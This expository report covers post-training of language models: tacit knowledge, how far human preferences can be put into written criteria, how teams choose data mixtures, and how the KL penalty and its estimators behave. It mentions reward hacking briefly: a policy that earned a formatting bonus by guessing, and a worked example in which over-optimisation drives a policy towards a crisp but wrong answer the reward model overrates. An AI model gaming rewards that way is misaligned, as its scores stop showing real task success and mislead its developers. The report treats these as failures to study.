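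Written knowledge can also become tacit. As people practise a procedure, its steps become habits, less closely tied to the original instructions. Researchers found that working engineers used parts of methods they had been taught without thinking of themselves as following a method. A laboratory could lose the reasons for its procedures this way without anyone deciding to withhold them.

### Five cases

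The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps it from being told. Relational tacit knowledge could be told, but isn't. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on a person's body and brain, as in riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community's practice, and people acquire it by taking part. Collins uses "tacit" more broadly than this report does, since most of his relational kind is only unwritten or secret.

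| Item | Vincenti's kind | Collins's kind | How someone else could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A riveter's sense of pressure | tacit | somatic | practise with the gun |
| A table of rivet strengths | descriptive | none, since it is explicit | read it |
| An unpublished data ratio | prescriptive | relational | ask, or persuade the company |
| A researcher's sense that a reward curve looks wrong | tacit, if questions cannot draw it out | somatic, partly collective | watch many runs and learn how they ended |
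| A rater's judgment that one answer is better | partly tacit | mainly collective | take part in the community whose standards apply |

The riveter is the standard example of tacit knowledge, but what is tacit for her could be explicit for a toolmaker. An engineer could fit a gauge to the gun and print the force in a manual. The toolmaker could use that number to set up a squeezing machine, while a learner would still have to train her arm to produce that force.

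The data ratio, by contrast, is a number, so it can be secret but not tacit. Still, it may be less useful than expected to whoever obtains it. Suppose a leaked document gives a mixture of 30 percent code. If the original team counted programming tutorials as web text and a second team counts them as code, both can train on 30 percent code and use noticeably different data. The convention is unwritten, but the second team could learn it by asking how the tutorials were classified, if they knew to ask.

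The reward curve is harder. It plots average reward over training and should normally rise. A researcher might stop a run because she dislikes how the curve is climbing and suspects that the policy is scoring without doing the task, as the Rufus-Air policy did when it collected a formatting bonus by guessing. If asked why, she might cite the curve's steepness, even though she let a run with a steeper curve continue last month.

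Suppose a researcher stops training runs on a feeling that they are going wrong. If an hour of patient questions brings out a list of signs, such as replies getting longer while their variety falls, her knowledge was unwritten. If the questions bring out nothing and she keeps being right, it is tacit. But if she never lets one of those runs continue to see what would happen, her feeling may be only a superstition. Nobody can tell without a record of her calls and how the runs turned out.

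The rater's difficulty is deciding what "better" means. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from food safety in which inspectors applying one written code to identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time. Extra rules did not reduce the disagreement, but having the inspectors review one another's work did, as one would expect if the missing standard was collective.

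### Can a fully specified run leave anything tacit?

There is a short argument that post-training, unlike riveting, has no tacit knowledge at all:

1. Code, data and settings fully specify every post-training run.
2. Whatever is fully specified is explicit.
3. Therefore nothing in post-training is tacit.

The first premise is close to true, if "settings" includes details such as software versions and random seeds. People do intervene in runs, but they can log what they did. Riveting differs because the riveter's arm is part of the process that makes the joint, and a drawing leaves it out. A computer makes all the updates in a training run, so repeating the run takes no skill like the riveter's.

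The second premise is weaker. A list of moves specifies a chess game completely, so anyone can replay the game from it, but the list won't enable them to win the next one. Similarly, a team with all of Amazon's files could in principle rebuild Rufus-Air. But with a different base model, they would have to decide which settings to keep, and the final configuration would not record what Amazon had tried and dropped.

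A defender of the argument can fairly answer that Amazon only had to write this down, and did. A configuration records what was done and not why, but the missing reasons are usually just unwritten, and Ryle allowed that people can in principle state reasons. The choice of the next run provides a better reply. A team might write the rule "lower the learning rate if the reward becomes unstable", but somebody still has to tell instability from ordinary noise. Any further rules for doing so would also have to be applied, as they did for the weak chess player.

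The defender can still propose that a program choose the next run by trying many settings and keeping the best. Where that works, people need less skill, but they still have to decide what the program may vary, how much computing time it may use and which score it should maximise. Neither side can settle by argument how much tacit skill those decisions take, because that depends on how actual laboratories work.

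Another weakness of the second premise is that something can be fully specified without being usefully explicit. A reward model is a file of exactly known numbers, but nobody can tell from them what makes one reply better than another. The training data records which reply each rater chose, but usually not why. Researchers can test whether the reasons could be written down with enough effort.

### How much of a preference fits into words

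In a large test of this kind, Spangher and colleagues gathered 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments about them, in coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgments came from ordinary life, as when editors chose stories for magazines, reviewers accepted papers, maintainers merged code and readers voted for jokes. The researchers used this data to build 42 tasks, each of which was to predict which texts people had favoured.

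They compared three kinds of predictor:

- V uses only programs, such as one that counts how many software tests a change fixes.
- VA adds criteria written in words, such as "every inference warranted", which a language model applies to each text.
- VAT is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained directly on the texts and the judgments as well as the scores from the criteria.

These correspond roughly to the rewards developers use in post-training: automatic checks, a language model judging by a rubric, and a reward model trained on preferences. The articulability gap is VAT's lead over VA, the part of a shared preference that a model could learn from examples but that the written criteria did not capture.

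They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a favoured text above one that people passed over. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that fits into words is

articulable share = (AUC of VA − 0.5) / (AUC of VAT − 0.5)

For upvotes on a forum of short stories, VA reached 0.665 and VAT 0.792. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives an articulable share of 0.165/0.292, or 57 percent. Across fields, the estimated articulable share was 85 percent or more in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, creative writing and peer review. On individual tasks, the remaining share reached 26 percent in mathematics and 28 percent in coding.

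Two of the results are surprising. Preferences among jokes were easy to explain, with written criteria covering about 85 percent of the predictable preference on a large joke forum. Programs that check correctness can be excellent at testing whether a final figure is right, but on a mathematics question site they barely predicted which answers people accepted, with an AUC of 0.55 at most. Written criteria about clear and complete reasoning reached 0.65 or 0.66.

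An obvious objection is that the criteria were just not good enough. Spangher and colleagues went on adding criteria to the short-story task, from 8 up to 144, and the AUC rose only from 0.607 to 0.665. To estimate what they had failed to find, they adapted a method that ecologists use to count animals. If μ is the fraction of proposals in the latest round that nobody had made before, and G is the accuracy that round added, then the value still to be found is at most about

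Gμ / (1 − μ)

This is the total if each further round adds only μ times as much as the one before. With a gain of 0.004 and one proposal in five new, only 0.001 would remain. The formula does not account for a rare but very valuable criterion turning up late, but it held at all 30 points where they stopped a search early and checked it against what came next. For the short stories, they estimated that the criteria could never exceed 0.668. Better judges and other ways of combining the scores did not close the gap either.

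The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. VAT can also learn cues that have nothing to do with quality, and as Spangher and colleagues removed such cues from the short-story task, its AUC fell from 0.79 towards 0.73. With 0.73 and 0.668 in the formula above, the articulable share rises from 57 to about 73 percent. Every criterion came from an existing collection or from a language model, and no expert in any of the fields wrote one for the study. An expert might know something the search missed, though the tutoring experiment is a reason not to count on that.

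Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations and called what was left a gap, without claiming to have measured tacit knowledge as a person holds it. They found larger gaps where more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks), and they read this as a sign of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. A more mundane explanation may be that thousands of voters with different tastes can produce a ranking that none of them would endorse, and such a ranking may be hard to put into words because it isn't any one person's judgment.

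The gap did matter for choosing between texts. When VAT and VA picked different research papers as the most likely to attract citations, VAT's pick was the actual winner 4.4 times as often. For short stories, the ratio was 1.5. A developer who rewards a policy only by written criteria could therefore miss some of what people like, though Spangher and colleagues have not yet trained a policy to test this. They also did not study paid raters who compare an assistant's replies. Those raters work from guidelines and may have preferences that are easier to state.

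If such raters have a standard they cannot state, a reward model can still learn part of it from their choices, much as an apprentice learns by watching. Putting what the model has learned into words is harder. Two people who read texts with large gaps could name clarity, novelty and a twist at the end, but often had trouble saying what those consisted of in a given text. Spangher and colleagues also searched VAT's internal features for something they could name. None of these attempts closed more than 0.025 of the gap. A team in that position could use its reward model every day and still be unable to tell a new rater exactly what to look for.

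## Choosing the data mixture

A reward model scores only replies to the prompts a team chooses. The team can easily list its data mixture, meaning the sources of training examples and how much of each it uses, in a table, but explaining the numbers is harder. Teams test a few of them, copy some from earlier projects and set the rest by judgment, and the table doesn't show which is which.

### From raw sources to a training set

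Teams collect prompts from people's conversations with chatbots, from exam and programming sites, and increasingly from other models. For Rufus-Air's instruction-following stage, Chang and colleagues first wrote a list of single requirements by hand, such as a limit on paragraph length. A language model combined these into prompts with two to six requirements each and wrote a small program to check each requirement. The team dropped any prompt that this model could not satisfy in four attempts, since it might be impossible. They also dropped prompts that their policy already got right more than 80 percent of the time.

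Reinforcement learning needs prompts that the policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, but the success rate Chang and colleagues accepted varied from stage to stage. For web search, they kept only questions that the policy answered correctly in one, two or three attempts out of eight, and ended up with about 2,200 of 36,614 candidates. For reasoning, they allowed a success rate of up to 80 percent but dropped problems the policy never solved. For coding, they kept unsolved problems in case the policy learned to solve them later. They give a sensible reason for each cut-off but don't compare it with any other.

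The Rufus-Air team fine-tuned its model on the replies in its public datasets without rewriting them. Other language models had written many of these replies, and a model can pick up unwanted habits from such data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes synthetic instructions that mentioned a cutoff date, the date a model's training data ends. Models trained on these instructions tended to invent cutoff dates and to open replies with "As an AI language model...". The OLMo team filtered the instructions out of the data for its later models.

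The next step is to remove test questions from the training data, since a model that has seen the answers will score too high. Chang and colleagues took about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test question and searched for them in the training conversations. If a conversation contained at least half of a question's phrases, they dropped the conversation. This removed 3,529 examples, 3,321 of them from a single collection of computer-generated terminal tasks. The search also flagged 11,874 examples for overlap with a software repair test, but the team inspected them and kept them because the shared text was standard testing code found in many programs. Closer checks on mathematics and science brought the total removed to 4,187, less than 0.05 percent of the data. The checks could still have missed thoroughly reworded questions.

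Then the team has to decide how much of each source to use. Even describing the decision takes care, because the shares depend on what one counts. This is the Rufus-Air fine-tuning mixture:

| Category | Examples | Share of examples | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tool use | 3,568,388 | 39.6% | 14.2% |
| General chat | 1,599,070 | 17.7% | 12.2% |
| Science and engineering | 1,359,334 | 15.1% | 8.8% |
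| Mathematics | 1,146,108 | 12.7% | 29.4% |
| Code | 792,807 | 8.8% | 15.7% |
| Coding with tools | 549,222 | 6.1% | 19.7% |

General tool use has the most examples and coding with tools the fewest, but coding with tools has far more tokens than general tool use because its average example is about nine times as long. The token share is the better guide to what the model practised, since each of those tokens counts towards the error. A team that copied the shares of examples but used shorter coding conversations would get a different mixture of tokens.

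The order of training stages also matters. Instruction-following training helped Rufus-Air more after the reasoning stage than straight after fine-tuning, perhaps because the policy had by then learned to reason through a list of requirements before answering.

Finally, teams add data where the model turns out to be weak. After the coding stage, Rufus-Air scored only 31.1 percent on a test of following instructions over several turns of conversation. The instruction-following stage included 13,000 conversations in which a second model, playing the user, changed its requirements and tried to get the assistant to make mistakes, and the score rose to 55.8 percent.

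### Why rules of thumb are needed

Suppose a team has eight sources and is considering five amounts of each: none, 25,000, 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000 examples. That makes 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Amazon's fine-tuning run took 13 days, and at that rate, trying every combination in turn would take nearly 14,000 years.

The team could instead choose a baseline and change one source at a time. With eight sources and four alternative amounts for each, this would take 33 runs, including the baseline. At 13 days each, the runs would still take 14 months, though smaller runs would be quicker.

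The 33 runs also can't detect interactions between sources. If extra mathematics data alone raises the average score by 3 points and extra code alone raises it by 2, adding both might raise it by 5. It might raise it by 8 if practice with code helps the model set out its calculations, or by only 1 if the two together crowd out ordinary conversation. The 33 runs would give the same results in all three cases. Testing each pair of sources at each pair of new amounts would take another 28 × 16 = 448 runs and still wouldn't detect interactions among three sources.

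If the length of the run is fixed, changing the amount of data from one source also changes the amount from others. More code means less of everything else, so when the model gets worse at conversation, the cause could be the added code or the reduction in conversation data.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a long account of how the company, which hosts open models and datasets, trained a small model called SmolLM3. It recommends testing a promising change against the baseline, adopting it if it helps, and testing the next change against the improved version. This keeps the number of experiments manageable and usually produces a good result, but the result can depend on which change the team tries first.

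Somebody therefore has to pick the few dozen mixtures worth trying, mostly by rules of thumb, which can be wrong. An obvious rule, to use the most learned text available, can fail for small models. Hugging Face warns that scientific papers can make them worse, probably because the papers' narrow academic style is so unlike the general text that models learn best from.

### Small models, separate skills and reading by hand

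One way to save computing time is to try the mixtures on a much smaller model. Small models are often no better than chance at mathematics and coding, however, so their test scores may reveal nothing about the data. To get round this, the Allen Institute team behind *Olmo 3* (2025) measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, whether or not it would have produced that answer. The measure, bits per byte, is

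bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

and lower is better. If training raises the probability of a five-byte answer from 0.1 to 1 percent, the model will still almost never give it, but the measure improves from about 2.0 to 1.3.

For post-training, Hugging Face almost never substitutes a different base model, because behaviour depends too much on the particular model. It saves time by using smaller datasets and simpler algorithms. Its fine-tuning tests usually made one pass through the data. Five passes through the baseline mixture nearly doubled one coding score, so a mixture that does best after one pass might not do best in the final run.

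The Allen Institute took a greater risk with model size, developing the Olmo 3 recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applying it to one with 32 billion. The learning rate did not carry over, so the team had to search for a suitable one for each base model. For fine-tuning, it tried four rates in parallel for 36 hours, each on 256 graphics processors.

A team can also tune each skill separately. Testing five amounts of each of eight sources takes 40 short runs. The team then either combines the best amounts, which works if the skills don't interfere with one another, or merges separately trained models. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes a version of merging that also speeds up the search. The team trains one expert model per source and then blends the experts, so a blend of 30 percent mathematics expert and 70 percent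 code expert stands in for a model trained on that mixture. Eight training runs are then enough to approximate any mixture of the sources, assuming a blended model behaves like one trained on blended data. Chang and colleagues mention training experts and having a single model learn from all of them, but they did not try it, so it is unknown whether it would have beaten their eight sequential stages.

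Testing different proportions will not reveal a fault in the data itself. Hugging Face staff discovered while chatting with unfinished versions of SmolLM3 that their processing code had deleted every system message, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The test scores had not shown the problem. Changing the proportions would not have helped, because none of the sources had any system messages left.

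### Which ratios did the open recipes test?

Several current recipes are based on the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 (2024). It used fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. When the institute adapted this recipe for OLMo 2, it selected the existing instruction datasets it considered best and added synthetic prompts, for a total of 939,104 prompts for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the team also tried leaving out all the multilingual data, because OLMo 2 was not meant for multilingual work. This experiment did not test how much multilingual data to use.

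Olmo 3 used about 2.1 million examples for fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's behaviour, reused this data and reprinted the counts. Examples of precise instruction following made up about 6.5 percent of the fine-tuning data but about 28 percent of the preference pairs. Tool use made up about 11 percent of the fine-tuning data and none of the pairs. A set called "Hardcoded" had just 69 examples. The team may have found that preference training was the better place to teach exact instructions, or good pairs may have been easier to make for that skill; the counts are consistent with both. Anyone who reuses the mixture, as *Alignment Pretraining* did, also uses its ratios without having tested the alternatives.

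Hugging Face tested more of its choices than most developers. Before fine-tuning SmolLM3, it gave the base model extra training on worked reasoning. In its comparison of two data collections, NVIDIA's worked better than OpenThoughts, and combining them worked best. After fine-tuning, the model with this extra training scored nearly three times as high on a mathematics competition and a coding test as the model without it. The team left a third collection out of the comparison because it had already reserved that data for fine-tuning.

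The team also varied the number of preference pairs from 2,000 to 340,000 and saw little change, except that the model's extended reasoning mode got somewhat worse above 100,000. The SmolLM3 run nevertheless used 169,000 pairs, and Hugging Face concluded that next time it could try out ideas with far fewer. For pretraining, *SmolLM3* promises the exact mixture for each of three stages and says that outsiders would otherwise need months to work out such details.

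Rufus-Air has the most detailed table of the four but the least evidence for its main ratios. Chang and colleagues tested several learning rates for fine-tuning but report no run with a different mixture. They say they wanted breadth and quality, which could justify many other tables. They don't explain why general tool use should supply 40 percent of the examples, or whether they chose that share deliberately. Since they used other people's datasets, it may partly reflect how much tool-use data had been published. They did compare alternatives for the prompts in the last stage, and mostly learned what to avoid.

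### The prompts that made Rufus-Air worse

Chang and colleagues considered three public collections of human preferences as sources of prompts for the last stage. Before training on them, they ran that stage's reward model on the replies already in each collection, both those that people had chosen and those they had rejected:

| Collection | Pairs | Pairs after filtering | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Average length of chosen reply (tokens) |
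|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 |

Judging by these figures, HelpSteer3 looks the safest choice. It has the widest gap between chosen and rejected replies, 6.65 points, so the reward model seems to separate them easily. HH-RLHF, collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, looks the weakest because it has the narrowest gap, 4.18 points, and very short replies.

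In training, however, the reward rose slowly with HelpSteer3's prompts while the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. The reward model could not reliably score the policy's new replies to such varied and complex prompts. Prompts about following instructions and using tools were also unsuitable, because the reward model could not determine whether a reply had met a complicated set of requirements. Unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF made the policy noticeably worse at coding and following instructions.

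Yet the team used HH-RLHF for the final model. They first removed pairs with a missing, empty or otherwise degenerate reply, about a third of the collection, and trained on the remaining 75,815 prompts. The policy's scores on the instruction-following and mathematics tests they monitored then changed by at most 1.3 points.

It isn't obvious why the filter helped. It removed pairs with bad replies, but this stage used only the prompts and had the policy write its own replies. Perhaps broken replies tend to accompany broken prompts, such as conversations cut off partway. Chang and colleagues don't explain this, nor do they say how many points were lost by using unfiltered prompts or why they passed over the Arena collection, which does not appear in any of the negative findings.

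It is also uncertain whether the filter fully protected coding. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the model scored 67.8 percent after the stage for coding with tools and 65.6 percent at the end of training. Web-search training came in between, and nobody ran the test right after it, so the drop could be due to that training, the stage that followed, or chance.

The findings are useful even without those details. A team that can rule out one of its eight sources has 78,125 mixtures to consider instead of 390,625. The findings also show that a reward model can separate old pairs of replies well and still be a poor guide to new ones, which would be expensive for another team to discover on its own.

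Such findings seldom reach papers. Hugging Face complains that research reports "only show what worked" and describe the work too favourably in hindsight. Incentives probably explain much of this. When a source makes the policy worse, the sensible choice is to drop it. To publish the result properly, the team would have to use more computing time on an option it has already rejected, to find out whether the cause was the data, a bug or bad luck. The result might also hold only for that base model and that reward model. Chang and colleagues reasonably compromised by reporting what went wrong without figures, but readers can't judge how serious the damage was.

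The National Bureau of Standards could publish the cracks in one maker's dimpled sheets more easily than a training team can publish its failed data mixtures. The Bureau had not made the sheets, but a training team has to report its own failures, usually after it has discarded the mixtures.

### Can a fitted law replace judgment?

For pretraining, researchers have tried to replace some of this judgment with an equation. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure, which they used in developing Olmo 3. A team trains small models, each on a different mixture, and fits an equation that predicts performance from the mixture's proportions. A program then searches for the proportions with the best predicted performance.

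The number of small models needed grows only linearly with the number of sources. Chen and colleagues train 3(m + 1) small models for m sources, so eight sources take 27 runs, compared with 33 when changing one source at a time. Each of their runs can also vary all the sources together. They tested the method through five revisions of their data, ending with 64 sources. The resulting mixtures improved a 1-billion-parameter model by about 12 percent over using each source in proportion to its size. The best mixture matched that baseline's performance in a third of the training steps.

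That is a strong result, but using the method requires choices of its own. Chen and colleagues list seven, and found that earlier researchers had often made them without giving a reason. Published methods used anywhere from 4 to 512 small models, and each came with a different kind of equation and evidence that it fitted well. The best kind of equation depends on how many small models the team trains, which helps to explain the disagreement. The mixture the program picks may also require more data from a good source than exists, so Chen and colleagues limited how often an example could repeat. The team also has to decide what counts as good performance. Chen and colleagues averaged results on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense questions, but a team that cared more about code would get a different "best" mixture from the same runs.

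Rankings from small models can also be wrong. RegMix, an earlier method, used models with only 1 million parameters and relied on the assumption that if one mixture beats another in a small model, it will usually do so in a large one. Chen and colleagues trained small models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was above 0.89 for small models with at least 15 million parameters, but 0.73 for those with 1 million. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.89 means that the small model ranks two randomly chosen mixtures correctly about 86 percent of the time, and 0.73 means about 77 percent. Two very good mixtures will be harder to rank correctly because they differ by less.

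The best mixture may also change with the size of the model. One well-known equation, the additive law, has roughly the form

L = E(p) + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's prediction error, p the mixture, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs. The mixture appears only in E, the error that would remain however large the model became. The mixture that makes E smallest therefore makes L smallest at every size, so a team using this law could find the best mixture on small models and keep it.

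*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found instead that as models grew, the best share of factual knowledge rose and the best shares of mathematics and code fell, apparently because larger models can absorb more facts. The additive law cannot describe this shift with any choice of constants.

A law that accounts for model size may solve the problem. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) fits such a law to small models and uses it to predict the best mixture for larger ones. At 700 million parameters, the predicted mixture beat the one that had been best at 200 million. In another test, the law was fitted only to models of 122 million parameters, and the mixture it predicted for 1 billion did as well as the additive law's choice, even though the additive law had been fitted to runs at 1 billion. So the failures across sizes may come from the particular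 equations used, though models of 1 billion parameters are still small and the comparison covered only a few mixtures.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to post-training. The laws predict how well a model will do on text with a known right answer, whereas a post-training team may care more about what its model refuses or whether it pads its replies. If Hugging Face is right that behaviour depends heavily on the base model, a team would have to fit a new law for each base model. The equations also treat the contents of each source as fixed and vary only its share of the mixture. Given the damage that unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts did to Rufus-Air, a law of this kind would probably have set their share close to zero. Chang and colleagues instead removed a third of the collection and used the rest for the whole stage.

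## Setting the KL penalty

Once a team has chosen its prompts, it has to decide how far reinforcement learning may move the policy away from the model it started as. Teams usually limit this drift with a KL penalty, which is measured from a fixed earlier model called the reference policy. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. Two teams can use the same β and get quite different policies, because several other choices in the code change what β does.

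### What the penalty does

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref, it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes the reply y, and E is the average over replies that the policy itself writes. A reply that the policy is twice as likely to write as the reference contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

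With r(y) as the reward for a reply, developers train the policy to maximise

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give as

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Its probability for each reply is the reference's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all replies add up to 1.

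Suppose the reference gives a wrong answer 90 percent of the time and the right answer 10 percent of the time, and the rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 1, the right answer's weight is 0.1 × e, or 0.27, and the wrong answer's stays at 0.9, so the right answer's new probability is 0.27/1.17, or 0.23. That probability is 0.45 at β = 0.5 and above 0.999 at β = 0.1. At these three values of β, the policy's divergence from the reference is about 0.07, 0.41 and 2.30 nats. A policy that always gave the right answer would be log 10 = 2.303 nats away, so reducing β below 0.1 would make almost no difference.

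### Over-optimising a reward model

Teams usually add the penalty because a policy may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

The petrol question from earlier shows how. Suppose the reference policy usually writes a rambling reply with no clear total, which the reward model scores at 0. One time in ten it gives the correct €56.70, which scores 1. One time in a thousand it writes the crisp but wrong "€65.70", which scores 3. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

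| β | Rambling | Correct | Crisp but wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 75.5% | 22.8% | 1.7% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 44.0% | 36.2% | 19.8% | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 3.00 |

As β falls, the average score keeps rising, but the share of correct replies rises at first and then drops to almost nothing. This is reward over-optimisation, and a team that watched only the score would miss it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how the effect scales in 2022. That year, OpenAI subtracted a KL penalty from the reward when it trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, on human preferences. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists over-optimisation, drifting language and the loss of earlier skills among the problems the penalty is meant to reduce.

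The penalty can't correct the reward model, however. It penalizes any departure from the reference, whether towards the correct reply or the crisp wrong one. In this example, no value of β raises the share of correct replies above about 36 percent. A better reward model, or a program that checks the total, would raise it much further.

### The same β on different rewards

The strength of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. If the two answers in the first example earned 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, β = 1 would produce the policy that β = 0.1 produced before. So a β chosen for a checker that returns 0 or 1 can't be reused for a reward model whose scores typically differ by 5 points.

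Some methods also rescale the reward during training. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Amazon used for most of Rufus-Air's reinforcement learning stages, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The standard version then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If rewards are 0 or 1 and each group has 16 answers, a group with one right answer has about half the standard deviation of a group with eight, so the division magnifies rewards about twice as much for the harder question. If the code adds the KL penalty after this step, the same β is about half as strong relative to the reward on the harder question.

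Chang and colleagues did not divide by the group's standard deviation in Rufus-Air's web-search stage, where a language model awarded partial credit and sometimes gave the same answer different grades. With the division, a lone success in a group of 16 would have counted as +3.75 whether it beat the others by a full point or a tenth of a point. In a paired test, the version without the division scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions, against 49.7 to 58.7 for the standard version at the same points in training. The change was sensible, but the stage's β is not comparable with one from standard GRPO.

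### Estimators and gradients

Computing the exact divergence would require summing over every possible reply, so training code estimates it from the replies the policy generates. The table applies the three common estimation formulas to the two-answer example at β = 0.5, where the policy gives the right answer with probability 0.45 and the true divergence is 0.41.

| Estimator | Formula | Value if the policy writes the right answer | Value if it writes the wrong one | Average |
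|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | log(π/π_ref) | 1.51 | −0.49 | 0.41 |
| K2 | ½[log(π/π_ref)]² | 1.13 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| K3 | log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

K1 and K3 both average to the true KL. K3 varies less from reply to reply and is never negative, so practitioners often prefer it. K3 comes from a blog post by John Schulman, and Tang and Munos note that it became popular without formal publication. K2 is biased, though its error is small when the two policies are close.

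A good estimate of the divergence does not guarantee good training, because training depends on the gradient, the direction in which each update moves the policy. Code can use the estimate in the reward or in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. InstructGPT subtracted it from the reward, so that replies with a high penalty became less likely. GRPO popularised adding it to the loss and letting the software differentiate it directly.

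Tang and Munos show that differentiating K1 in the loss produces no penalty on average. The software treats the sampled reply as given and asks only how log π changes. Write p for the probability of the right answer and ∇ for the gradient. Averaged over the two answers, the gradient is

p·∇log p + (1 − p)·∇log(1 − p) = ∇p + ∇(1 − p) = 0

because the probabilities must always add up to 1. The individual updates are not zero, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy back. A team that raised β tenfold in such code might conclude that the policy was insensitive to β, when in fact the code had never applied the penalty.

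K3 in the loss does pull the policy back, but towards a different target. Its average gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference's replies instead of the policy's. The best policy then becomes

π*(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the two-answer example, the right answer's final probability depends on the code as follows:

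| β | Penalty as intended | K3 in the loss | K1 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 | 1 |

The K1 column doesn't account for noise. K3 in the loss is looser than the intended penalty at β = 1 and tighter at β = 0.1, so no single conversion factor would make the two equivalent. It is tighter at low β because KL(π_ref‖π) becomes very large when the policy stops producing something the reference often produces. Terminology also varies, with Shah and colleagues using "reverse" for KL(π‖π_ref) and Tang and Munos using it for KL(π_ref‖π).

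Tang and Munos call K3's pull on the policy incidental because it comes entirely from the terms π_ref/π − 1, which are there to reduce noise in the estimate. K2, conversely, has the wrong value but gives the correct gradient when differentiated. Tang and Munos warn that these mistakes could affect widely used open-source training libraries and later papers that copied the design of GRPO's loss.

Shah and colleagues tested how much the choice matters in practice. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics, with values of β from 0.05 to 1:

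- K1 in the reward, which has the correct gradient, trained stably.
- K1 in the loss was unstable at some values of β.
- K3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every β.
- K3 in the loss trained stably despite its incorrect gradient.

Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward produced the better models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative lead was about 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not in the training data. For Llama, the lead was about 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on the sciences. The ranking is fairly convincing because it held for both models, but the size of the advantage is much less certain.

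The result may not extend to every kind of language model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared the estimators on diffusion models, which refine text repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. K3 was severely unstable on these models, and the paper's method uses K2. To reduce noise, *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an estimator whose value and gradient are both correct on average and vary less than those of K1.

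### Tokens, targets and resets

The divergence for a whole reply is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual arrangement, in which the code subtracts the penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end of the reply. If a policy drifts by an average of 0.001 nats per token, the total is 1 nat for a reply of 1,000 tokens and 30 nats for one of 30,000. At β = 0.1, the penalties would be 0.1 and 3, so a correct answer worth 1 point would outweigh the penalty for the short reply but not for the long one. A team could average the penalty over the tokens instead of summing it, but for the short reply this would be like dividing β by 1,000.

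Applying the KL penalty to each token separately in the loss also ignores how earlier tokens affect the penalty on later ones. An unusual first sentence, for example, may commit the policy to a line of reasoning that the reference model would rarely follow, which raises the penalty on many later tokens. As Tang and Munos point out, a per-token loss therefore gives at best part of the gradient for the whole reply.

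Some code adjusts β automatically. The team chooses a target divergence from the reference, and a controller raises β when the policy is above the target and lowers it when the policy is below. In the two-answer example, a target of 0.41 nats would lead to β = 0.5. If someone doubled the rewards, the controller would double β and the policy would end up in the same place. An adaptive scheme therefore handles changes in reward scale better than a fixed β, but the initial β in a configuration file no longer describes the constraint. Standard DPO has no such controller, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that its β is a fixed part of the loss.

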